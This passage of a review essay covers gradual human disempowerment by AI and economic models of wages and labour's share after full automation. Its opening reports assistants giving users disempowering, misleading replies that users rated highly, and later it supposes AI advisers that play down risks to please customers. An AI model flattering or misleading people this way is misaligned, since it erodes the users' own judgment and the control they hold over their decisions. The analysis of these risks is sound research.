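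Companies use human ratings to train their models, so Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would reinforce the problem. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not make such replies much more or less common.

In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The cause is uncertain. New models came out at about that time, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show what people did afterwards.

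The study offers little evidence about whether humanity as a whole will lose control. Someone misled by a chatbot still has a vote and perhaps a job, while someone who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values might have no influence because nobody needs them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the larger scenario could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

The study's findings suggest a connection to gradual disempowerment. Before people have to compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Teams that work more efficiently could win even if what they produce doesn't reflect their members' values, and important work would then drift away from what people care about. The study did not test this. It contributes most clearly to the dispute about culture, where it weakens the hope that consumers' choices will keep AI in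 check.

### How losses in one system weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues think that as people lose influence over the economy, they would also find it harder to regain it through politics or public opinion. Companies that gain from automation have a reason to influence laws and attitudes in its favour, and their growing profits give them the means to do so. Governments could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise.

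Suppose nurses campaign for a law requiring human staff on every hospital ward. They need money, public sympathy, and politicians who want their votes. If AI has already replaced half the nurses, their union collects about half as much in dues, while the hospitals have saved on wages and can spend more on lobbying. Voters may also ask an AI assistant whether human nurses are worth the cost.

How far this goes depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. If each loss of influence causes another half as large, an initial loss of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, but the total never exceeds 20. If each loss causes another of the same size, the process continues until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways in which losses could spread, but do not estimate how large each loss would be relative to the one before. So their argument makes some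 loss of influence likely but does not show that it would be total.

### Would people fight back?

The ratio would be lower if people resisted. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario has feedback that makes things worse but almost no negative feedback, meaning reactions that grow with the harm and hold it back. In the scenario, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he considers unlikely given how people have responded to new technology before.

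In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. People have already begun resisting AI through hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations of displaced workers.

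He also thinks people react to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

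Such a conflict could begin before AI can replace everyone. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. If that expectation led governments to stop or redirect AI development, the prediction of disempowerment would help prevent it. He also expects countries to differ, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

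His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that the losses in each system would make this harder and, as Jedlička acknowledges, they also expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. But they give little evidence that resistance would fail, and over decades it would have a lot of time to succeed.

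The history doesn't prove him right either. By his own account, the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, even though employers at the time still needed workers. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios needed them, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs would not hurt their former employers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early in a slow takeoff, while people can still withhold something valuable. Differences between countries help only if those that limit AI can stay independent while others race ahead.

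Jedlička concedes much of this. He writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He thinks the outcome is open, which is a weaker claim than that people will keep control, but it still casts doubt on the final step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

### Would aligned AI advisers prevent it?

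People might also avoid disempowerment by asking AI systems to warn them of it. In response to the production web scenario, Christiano argued that an aligned AI chief executive would warn its board of danger, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the idea to whole countries. If researchers solve alignment, the leaders of the main AI companies and states could have truthful, superintelligent assistants that would tell them if they were about to lose control. The leaders would have strong selfish reasons to listen.

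The essay also argues that these leaders could cooperate, because only a few dozen people would need to agree. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. The essay acknowledges that all of humanity could lose control even with aligned AI, but its guess is that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

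*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues against a related proposal to give every citizen an aligned AI. Companies and governments would have AIs too, and could afford much better ones. Someone who sues a large corporation today faces a better legal team, but both sides still rely on human brains, so the individual can sometimes outthink the company. A citizen's cheap AI would probably lose to the most powerful model money could buy.

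The corporation's AI systems could also share information and pursue a single plan, while citizens' AI systems would serve millions of people who want different things and might struggle to act together. The essay concludes that personal AI would help a little, but that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have them all debate in a kind of giant parliament. He thought this would work only if the government also banned more powerful private systems.

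There is no good evidence yet on how negotiations between stronger and weaker AI systems would turn out. The essay calls for a theory of this but doesn't offer one. Its author's research group tried to study the question by having AI systems bargain with each other, but had to cut nearly all of the work for lack of money.

The two essays are largely compatible because they are about different people. One gives good reasons to think that ordinary citizens could lose influence even with loyal advisers, and the other that the people who run the largest companies and states would keep theirs. Together they make rule by a few people look more likely than a world that nobody controls, though the difference might not matter much to everyone else.

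Leaders might still ignore the warnings. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that a perfectly aligned personal AI would not stop competition that leaves everyone worse off. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have loyal human advocates, but other people in the city care only about their own growth. The advocates can see what is happening to the forest, but that alone doesn't save it.

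People may also choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes this in its most sympathetic version of the scenario, where about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, most of whom prefer AI that plays down the risks. Customers who insist on the truth use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make this more believable, at least for ordinary users, but heads of government have more to lose from bad advice and can pay for better.

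The sceptical essay also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run a hospital or a ministry much better. 80,000 Hours describes versions of disempowerment that would look like a utopia, with happy people in a society controlled by benevolent AI. Such a society might be good to live in, but if the AI turned out to be less benevolent than it seemed, people could no longer change how society was run.

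### What the paper proposes

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics, so that governments can recognise the danger early. To limit AI's influence, they suggest that governments could require human oversight of important decisions and place progressive taxes on revenue from AI, while social norms could encourage people to keep making their own choices.

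A third group of proposals would give people more power. It includes stronger democratic institutions, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other machines. The final proposal is research into how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems can keep producing what people value, which is called ecosystem alignment.

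Many of these ideas face the same competitive pressure that causes the problem, since human oversight slows down the firms that have it. AI delegates avoid some of this slowdown, but companies with better AI could overpower them more easily than the other remedies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop gradual disempowerment.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the problem is less urgent. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a gradual loss of influence would let people study the problem as it developed, with better AI to help them. That is a sensible reason to put off the details of a tax or an oversight law, but not to put off measurement, because people would be losing the influence they need to respond, and a warning would be useful only if it came while voters and workers could still act on it.

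## Restrepo's model: wages when computers can do all work

The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that production could one day run without people. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models this case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He finds that people would still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, but that wages would shrink towards zero as a share of national income. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI, since May 2025. This possible conflict of interest is more of a concern for his assumptions than for his algebra, which anyone can check.

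### The two assumptions

Restrepo first assumes that AGI arrives. For each kind of work, some finite amount of compute (computing capacity) can then replace one person. He calls this amount α (alpha). If cooking has an α of 10, 10 units of compute can do as much cooking in an hour as one cook.

His second assumption is that the economy's total compute, Q, keeps growing without limit.

The first assumption allows for jobs that computers could do but don't, because the compute is more useful elsewhere. It also covers physical work, since computers can control robots. For that work, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy. Restrepo includes therapy too, assuming that some amount of compute, possibly an enormous amount, would make up for a machine therapist not being human. The assumption is false if people will always insist on a human for certain services.

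### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while both its amount and the value of a little more of it stay within limits. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and possibly academic economics.

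Computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food. The number of farmers is limited, so an extra hour of farming would become increasingly valuable as the rest of the economy grew. The compute needed to replace that hour would stay the same, so at some point it would be worth using computers. The economy therefore still needs bottleneck work, but no longer needs people to do it.

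### Turning workers into compute

The rest of the derivation is easiest to follow when all work is a bottleneck. For each task, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q_task/α

where L is the number of people doing the task and Q_task is the compute assigned to it. Multiplying both sides by α gives

αX = αL + Q_task.

A person doing the task is therefore worth α units of compute. Across all tasks, the economy behaves as if it had a single pool of compute, made up of its real compute plus the compute its workers save. Once there is enough real compute to do part of every task, firms can divide this pool between tasks however they like.

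Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work produces twice as much output. Output is then a fixed number, A, multiplied by the size of the pool. The pool is largest when each person does whichever of their possible tasks has the highest α. Restrepo calls that highest α the person's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If H is the number of people with a given skill, output is

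Y = A(Q + sum of CEU × H)

where the sum runs over all skills.

Suppose an economy makes only meals, and each meal takes one hour of farming and one hour of cooking. Replacing a farmer takes 2 units of compute and replacing a cook takes 10, so making a meal entirely by machine takes 12 units for an hour, and A is 1/12. Ten people can do either job. They should all cook, because each cook saves 10 units and each farmer would save only 2. With 1,200 units of real compute, the pool is 1,200 + 10 × 10 = 1,300, enough for about 108 meals an hour.

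One more cook adds 10 units to the pool, or 10/12 of a meal, so competing firms pay cooks 0.83 meals an hour. A firm that had to pay more would use compute instead. If a firm tried to pay less, its rivals would hire the cook to free up their own compute.

| Compute | Meals per hour | Wage in meals per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,200 | 108 | 0.83 | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 1,008 | 0.83 | 0.8% |
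| 120,000 | 10,008 | 0.83 | 0.1% |

Without machines, five people farm and five cook, and each earns half a meal an hour. Machines raise the wage to 0.83 meals an hour, and it stays there however much compute the economy adds. Total income keeps growing with compute, so the labour share, which is the part of income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero.

Strikes would also lose their force. If all ten people stopped work, the economy with 120,000 units of compute would lose only 0.1 percent of its meals. Restrepo's title refers to this. He points out that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, and he thinks work has given people the sense that others would miss them.

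### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep wages growing

Economists often answer fears about automation with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. In his example, Portugal can make both wine and cloth with less labour than England can. Both countries still gain if Portugal makes wine, England makes cloth, and they trade, because Portugal's labour is limited and making cloth would leave it less time to make wine.

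By the same reasoning, people still have something to sell even if machines are better at every job. Compute is limited too, and a cook frees up 10 units of it for other uses, so wages stay above zero.

As farming expands, machines have to cook as well as farm. If people did all the cooking, ten cooks could make only ten meals an hour, and any food the machines grew beyond that would go to waste. The compute that machines use to cook then sets the price of cooking, which keeps cooks from becoming very valuable. Restrepo notes that trade theory doesn't require both countries to specialise. A large country that trades with a tiny one may make both goods and set their relative price.

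Comparative advantage therefore determines which jobs people take, but it doesn't make their pay keep up with the economy, because a cook saves the same 10 units of compute whether the economy has a thousand units or a billion.

The limit also applies to supplementary work. People may keep some of these jobs permanently, but only because they do them for less than the compute would cost. If a potter's wage rose above that cost, firms would automate pottery.

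Better technology could still raise wages. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, each unit of compute and each worker produces more every year. His equations imply that if compute grows 20 percent a year and technology grows 10 percent, wages grow 10 percent a year and output grows 30 percent. Workers in this version of the model could become very rich, even though labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

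### How much compute would it take?

To give a sense of scale, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, which comes to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. He puts the capacity of all the economy's computers at about 10^21 operations a second. That capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the total for human brains.

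His figure for computers relies on a 2023 estimate and is out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. An H100 performs roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15 operations a second, depending on how precisely it stores numbers. The chips sold add up to 2 to 4 × 10^22 operations a second, which leaves 11 to 19 doublings before computers match human brains. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or one doubling about every nine months. At that pace, the remaining doublings would take about 8 to 14 years.

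At that point, labour could receive at most half of national income under Restrepo's formula, and ten doublings later at most 0.1 percent. Today the formula gives a limit of more than 99.9 percent, which is uninformative because labour's actual share is around 60 percent.

These dates are very rough, because the operations in a brain are a poor stand-in for compute-equivalent units. Wages depend on how much compute a machine needs to do the same job, and the machine may do it in a completely different way. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer can do a sum in one operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. A machine may therefore need far less compute to do a bookkeeper's job than the bookkeeper's brain uses, but it could need more for a job that depends on something machines do clumsily.

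The chip count also has problems. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy because it uses each chip's peak speed on paper. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so the same number of operations now does more work.

A worker's pay depends on how much compute their job needs compared with other work, so more efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower wages. If farming and cooking both needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would make twice as many meals and the cook would still earn 0.83. If only cooking's α fell, from 10 to 5, a meal would need 7 units and the cook's wage would fall to 5/7, or 0.71.

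### Wages can rise first and then collapse

Restrepo describes two ways to reach full automation. In one, people know how to automate work before they have enough compute to do it. Firms then automate gradually as compute grows, and total wages rise throughout, although workers with particular skills may earn less for a while. In the other, compute is plentiful but people don't yet know how to automate the work. Firms adopt each method as soon as it works, so wages can fall suddenly.

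Suppose the meal economy has 1,200 units of compute, and machines can farm but not cook. All ten people cook, and together they produce ten meals an hour. Most of the compute sits idle, so firms pay nothing for it, and each cook earns one meal an hour. Once machines can also cook, output rises from 10 meals an hour to 108, but the wage falls from 1 meal an hour to 0.83.

Korinek and Suh study this kind of fall in detail. In their model, machines take over tasks from the simplest to the most complex, and one unit of capital can replace one worker in any automated task. The tasks are strong complements, so a shortage of one holds up all the others. One of their examples has 10 units of capital for every worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between tasks. Their formula gives these results:

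| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and the abundance of everything else makes those tasks more valuable. But as automation continues, workers crowd into fewer tasks, and eventually there are more than enough workers to do them. As automation rises from 82 to 91 percent, the wage falls by about 85 percent, even though there are still tasks that only people can do.

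Over time, the economy also builds more machines, which makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that date.
- If it takes only 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3.
- If AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail remains for people, wages collapse and start to recover around year 9, once there are enough machines.
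- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages rise forever.

Restrepo's first assumption does not hold on the last two paths, because there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

The first two paths end much as Restrepo's model does, with workers earning what it costs to replace them. Korinek and Suh choose their starting values to match a labour share of 66 percent, and those values imply a starting wage of about 1.4. The wage then collapses to 0.5, so workers lose about 64 percent of their pay, while the economy goes on to grow 18 percent a year.

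Restrepo finds instead that average wages end up higher than before AGI, because he starts from a different economy. His pre-AGI economy has no compute, like the meal economy in which ten people make five meals by hand. Korinek and Suh start from an economy like today's, where machines already do much of the work and make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If they started with no automation, the wage would begin at 0.5 as well, and workers would end up no worse off. Restrepo's result is correct, but a worker who wants to know whether they will earn less than they do now needs Korinek and Suh's comparison.

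### Why a falling labour share has gone with rising wages

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion from historical data. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, automation can reduce it and still raise wages, because output grows by more than enough to offset the smaller share.

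They estimate that the share is too high in this sense in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, would raise wages by about 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

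In Korinek and Suh's table, the labour share falls between 50 and 82 percent automation while wages almost triple. The share falls again between 82 and 88 percent, but this time wages halve. Autor and Kausik's data come from economies that still needed people for many tasks. The data therefore suggest that rich countries have been on the rising part of the wage curve, but they can't show how close the peak is.

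The estimates also depend on why the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik assume that new technology or investment reduces it. They expect wages to fall if companies instead take a larger share because they face less competition.

The estimate also depends on the choice of units, because it uses the logarithm of the dollars of capital per hour of work. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would make that logarithm negative, and the main term in the formula would then imply that a lower labour share reduces output. Changing the units doesn't change the economy, so the 2.4 and 16 percent figures are much less reliable than the theorem.

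### Could people be outbid for land and energy?

Restrepo supports his claim about average wages with a thought experiment. If AGI made workers poorer, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. The ten people in the meal economy could always leave and make five meals an hour by hand, so they would never accept less than half a meal an hour each.

But they would need land, which the example treats as free and unlimited. If automated farms want the same land and can pay more for it, these people can no longer live as they did before. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the economy relies on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them.

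Restrepo gives two reasons not to worry too much. AGI should help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still be higher than before. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant farm worker owns no land, and higher rents would make her poorer.

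Korinek and Suh rerun the version of their model in which people always have some tasks left, but add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The resource's owners receive 10 percent of national income. Wages now peak after about 10 years instead of rising forever. After 25 years, workers earn no more than the machines that could replace them.

In their formula, once machines and workers are interchangeable, a tenfold increase in the total number of both cuts the wage by 21 percent and raises the rent on land almost eightfold, so land becomes ten times as expensive relative to wages. A worker who spent 5 percent of her pay on the land used for her food and housing would need 50 percent for the same land. After a hundredfold increase, she would need five times her entire wage, so she couldn't live on her pay even though she still had a job.

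Better technology would not close this gap in the model, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. But technology such as higher-yielding crops could reduce how much land each person needs, and people without land could get by if that amount fell as fast as rents rose relative to wages. Competition for farmland may also be weaker than the model implies, since data centres and solar panels can be built in deserts.

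Energy could become scarce in the same way, though AI still uses little of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the power needed to run OpenAI's computing rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

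Even on the low estimate of the brain's computing power, matching 8 billion people would take about 40 billion H100s. These would draw about 27,000 gigawatts, more than the roughly 20,000 gigawatts humanity now uses in all forms of energy. So chips must become much more efficient, or the energy supply must grow enormously, before compute can grow as Restrepo assumes.

If energy stayed scarce, more efficient chips could push wages below what workers need to survive. On the same estimate, replacing one person takes five H100s, which draw about 3.3 kilowatts, while a person's food provides about 0.1 kilowatts. If chips became 33 times more efficient, the machine would run on as little energy as the worker eats. If energy were the only real cost, the worker's wage would then buy just enough energy to keep her alive, and any further improvement in chips would push it below that. The cost of building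 chips would keep the wage somewhat higher, but food also costs much more than the same amount of energy from electricity.

People who own a house, farmland or a share of the compute could still live comfortably, because the prices that ruin tenants would make them rich. Governments could also reserve land and power for people, or tax the firms that outbid them. Workers who have only their wages would depend on such measures.

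## Concerts and care: whether demand for human work keeps the labour share up

Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply if customers insist on a human. A live concert, for example, is a human-intrinsic good, meaning a good or service whose value depends on a person providing it. If people spend enough of their income on such goods, the labour share could stay high even after machines can do everything else.

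In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Trammell gives the best argument that demand for human work will keep the labour share up, then explains why he expects the share to fall anyway.

### How a mild taste for human work can take over spending

Trammell describes a consumer's preferences with this formula:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is utility, the economists' term for satisfaction, and e is about 2.718. K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services can add at most 1, so nobody in this example needs human services to live well.

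Consumers move their money to whatever gives them more utility for the next dollar, so prices end up proportional to the utility of one more unit. That is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the amount people spend on it, so labour's share is

Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)).

People have only so many working hours, so L stays at 1 however many machines there are.

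| Machine-made goods (K) | Utility of one more unit of them | Wage, in machine-made goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 810 | 99% |

When machine-made goods double from 5 to 10, the utility of one more unit falls to less than a hundredth of what it was. People consume twice as many of these goods but spend far less on them. At K = 10, machine-made goods provide 94 percent of people's utility but account for about 1 percent of their spending. Tap water is similar today. People would die without it but spend most of their money on other things.

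Human services are also a luxury in this example, meaning that richer people spend a larger share of their budget on them. When K is 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none. The share of the budget spent on human services approaches five-sixths for an extremely rich person.

Standard growth models leave out both effects. Most have a single product, "output", which people can either consume or turn into capital, one for one. Labour then keeps its share only if production of everything, including more machines, depends on it. Trammell finds it more plausible that robots will build robots without human help while people still want human singers. Capital would then become much cheaper relative to concerts, but a model with one product can't represent that change in relative prices. Workers may even do better if nobody needs them to build machines, because machine-made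 goods then become plentiful sooner. Most models also assume that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good, so nothing is a luxury.

### Why the labour share could fall anyway

In the formula, human labour is the only thing in limited supply. Trammell lists other scarce things, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. If land entered the formula exactly as labour does, land and labour would each end up with about half of all spending. With ten such goods besides labour, labour would get about 9 percent. Competition from other scarce goods limits the labour share but doesn't push it to zero, unless people keep finding more scarce things to want. None of these goods dominates spending yet. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and only about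 half of that is wages.

Contests could also absorb a lot of what machines produce. Armies, lawyers, hackers and advertisers are useful mainly for beating other people's, so if everyone doubles their spending, nobody gains an advantage. In the simplest case, the value of one more unit halves each time the total doubles, and the contest takes a constant share of income. That would keep labour's share of income below 100 percent but wouldn't reduce it to zero.

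Some contests may turn out differently. Lawsuits could take a falling share of the economy, because beyond some point more legal work can't change what the evidence shows. If the larger force almost always wins a war, each side would want more weapons however many it had, and war could take a rising share. An arms race could therefore drive the labour share towards zero, but only if the rivals stayed evenly matched and never agreed to stop.

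Some buyers may have an unlimited appetite for certain things. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants to use her capital to create happy artificial minds. If each unit she spends on this gives her 0.01 units of utility, however many minds already exist, she would keep about 7 units of machine-made goods for herself and spend the rest on new minds. If everyone shared her preferences, labour's share would fall from 79 percent at K = 10 to 27 percent at K = 100 and 3.5 percent at K = 1,000. Other people might have the same unlimited appetite for longer lives or space exploration.

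Most people probably don't want unlimited amounts of what capital can provide, but a few who do could be enough to bring the labour share down. They have more reason to save, and could eventually own most of the world's wealth. Competition for status may help them. Billionaires can show off by hiring a large entourage or by owning a rocket company, and those who invest get richer.

In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell discussed this with Alex Imas, the Google DeepMind economist who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*. Imas pointed out that the great industrialists built libraries and eventually died. Trammell replied that their fortunes shrank because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Much longer lives, or trusts that only reinvest, would prevent this. Imas thought it unusual to want to keep reinvesting, but had no answer to the point that a couple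 of exceptions might be enough.

Human services also take up the customer's time. To show why this matters, Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human services, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. When machine-made goods are plentiful, e^(−K) is close to zero, so switching an hour to a human service gains 1 and loses N. If N is above 1, nobody wants human services even for free. Trammell expects this to happen to taxi drivers, because rich passengers who prefer a driverless car wouldn't accept a free ride with a driver.

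This formula exaggerates the effect because it makes every hour with a human equally valuable. Someone who would give up the twentieth hour each week might still want the first. The argument is also weaker for care than for entertainment, since a patient who wants a person beside her while she hears a diagnosis isn't giving up a better way to spend that time. But if machine-made experiences keep improving, people will probably spend less time on human ones, and the share of many services could fall close to zero.

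Trammell's argument about new products is his most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on wars or unusual people. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

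To include invention, he uses the formula

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where N is the most utility that machine-made goods can provide. If N is 10 and K is 100, labour's share is 99 percent. If new products raise N to 100, it is 1 percent. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether invention keeps up with production, and AI would speed up both.

A famous name gives a product little protection from new rivals. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20 percent today, even though its maker could limit supply to keep the price up. Trammell concedes that people may be different from products. Chess fans pay more to watch humans than computers, and perhaps no invention will ever be more entertaining than Lionel Messi. He still concludes that demand for human-intrinsic goods will slow the fall in the labour share without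 reversing it.

### Imas's case for the relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas is more optimistic about jobs. He expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. In the interview with Patel, he said that doctors are a better example than ballerinas. A machine could fill in a doctor's insurance forms and work out the diagnosis, but patients might pay extra to hear the result from a person. That would keep the doctor employed even if machines did the rest of the job.

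Imas also cites Starbucks, whose product is easy to automate. The company tried running its cafes with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

Imas's broader argument comes from the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in prices for most of the rest. If AI makes people richer, their spending should move towards whatever rich people buy more of. The top fifth of American households by income spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment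 and education.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but he doesn't expect it to reach zero. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those workers, such as the people who process hospital bills, do jobs that customers would happily leave to a machine, so the figure overstates demand for human contact.

Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that comparing rich and poor people today can't settle the question, because both groups choose from the same products. Someone in medieval England with forty times the average income may have spent a lot on servants and musicians. An American on $40,000 a year is also rich by medieval standards, but spends the money on things that didn't exist then. Both men cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend more of their budget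 on labour-intensive products. Hubmer also found that the US labour share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology made capital more useful.

Imas agreed in the interview that new machine-made products could outweigh demand for human services if they arrive fast enough. He said nobody has the data to tell whether this will happen. Researchers would need to ask customers, job by job, how much more they would pay to keep a person involved.

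### What people pay for a human maker

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 percent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for work by AI. But people often behave differently when they spend their own money.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half knew that AI had written it, and the other half believed it was by the author Jason Brown. Those who knew rated the story less authentic and more predictable. But the average amount participants would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending differed by only 0.2 cents between the two groups. About 37 percent said they would pay more for human writing, yet even they offered about the same whether they thought the story was by AI or by Brown. Participants made this choice in private, halfway through the story,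 so the experiment can't show whether people would start a story by AI or pay more for a human one to impress their friends.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants. People designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and their games competed with ones that AI had designed alone. In the first of three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for about a minute and 37 cents for a human-designed one. They preferred the AI's games even though it wrote only one set of instructions for each and couldn't test the result, whereas people had three rounds to test and improve theirs. Buyers also valued the AI's games above those of professional game developers, graphic designers and other creative workers, who had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

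Knowing who had designed each game made almost no difference to buyers' preference for AI games. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more for AI games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that the money would go to the human designer didn't shift their preference towards human-designed games either.

These results are bad news for people who design ordinary games or write ordinary stories. They are weaker evidence about entirely human work, because AI wrote the code for every game, even those people designed. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that their findings may not apply in markets with superstars, such as music, or when the buyer knows the maker.

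Imas found that people pay a premium for some human-made objects. In experiments he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more. He told Patel that people valued a unique human print much more than a unique AI one, but that the price of the human print dropped a lot when there were 500 copies. Buyers apparently wanted a connection with the artist, which a mass-produced object couldn't give them. If so, the premium would help painters who sell one-off works more than it would help designers who sell thousands of copies.

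Live events offer a similar connection. According to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026), the concert company Live Nation drew a record 159 million fans to its shows in 2025 and took in more than $25 billion in revenue. But even if all that money had come from Americans, it would have been less than 0.1 percent of US GDP.

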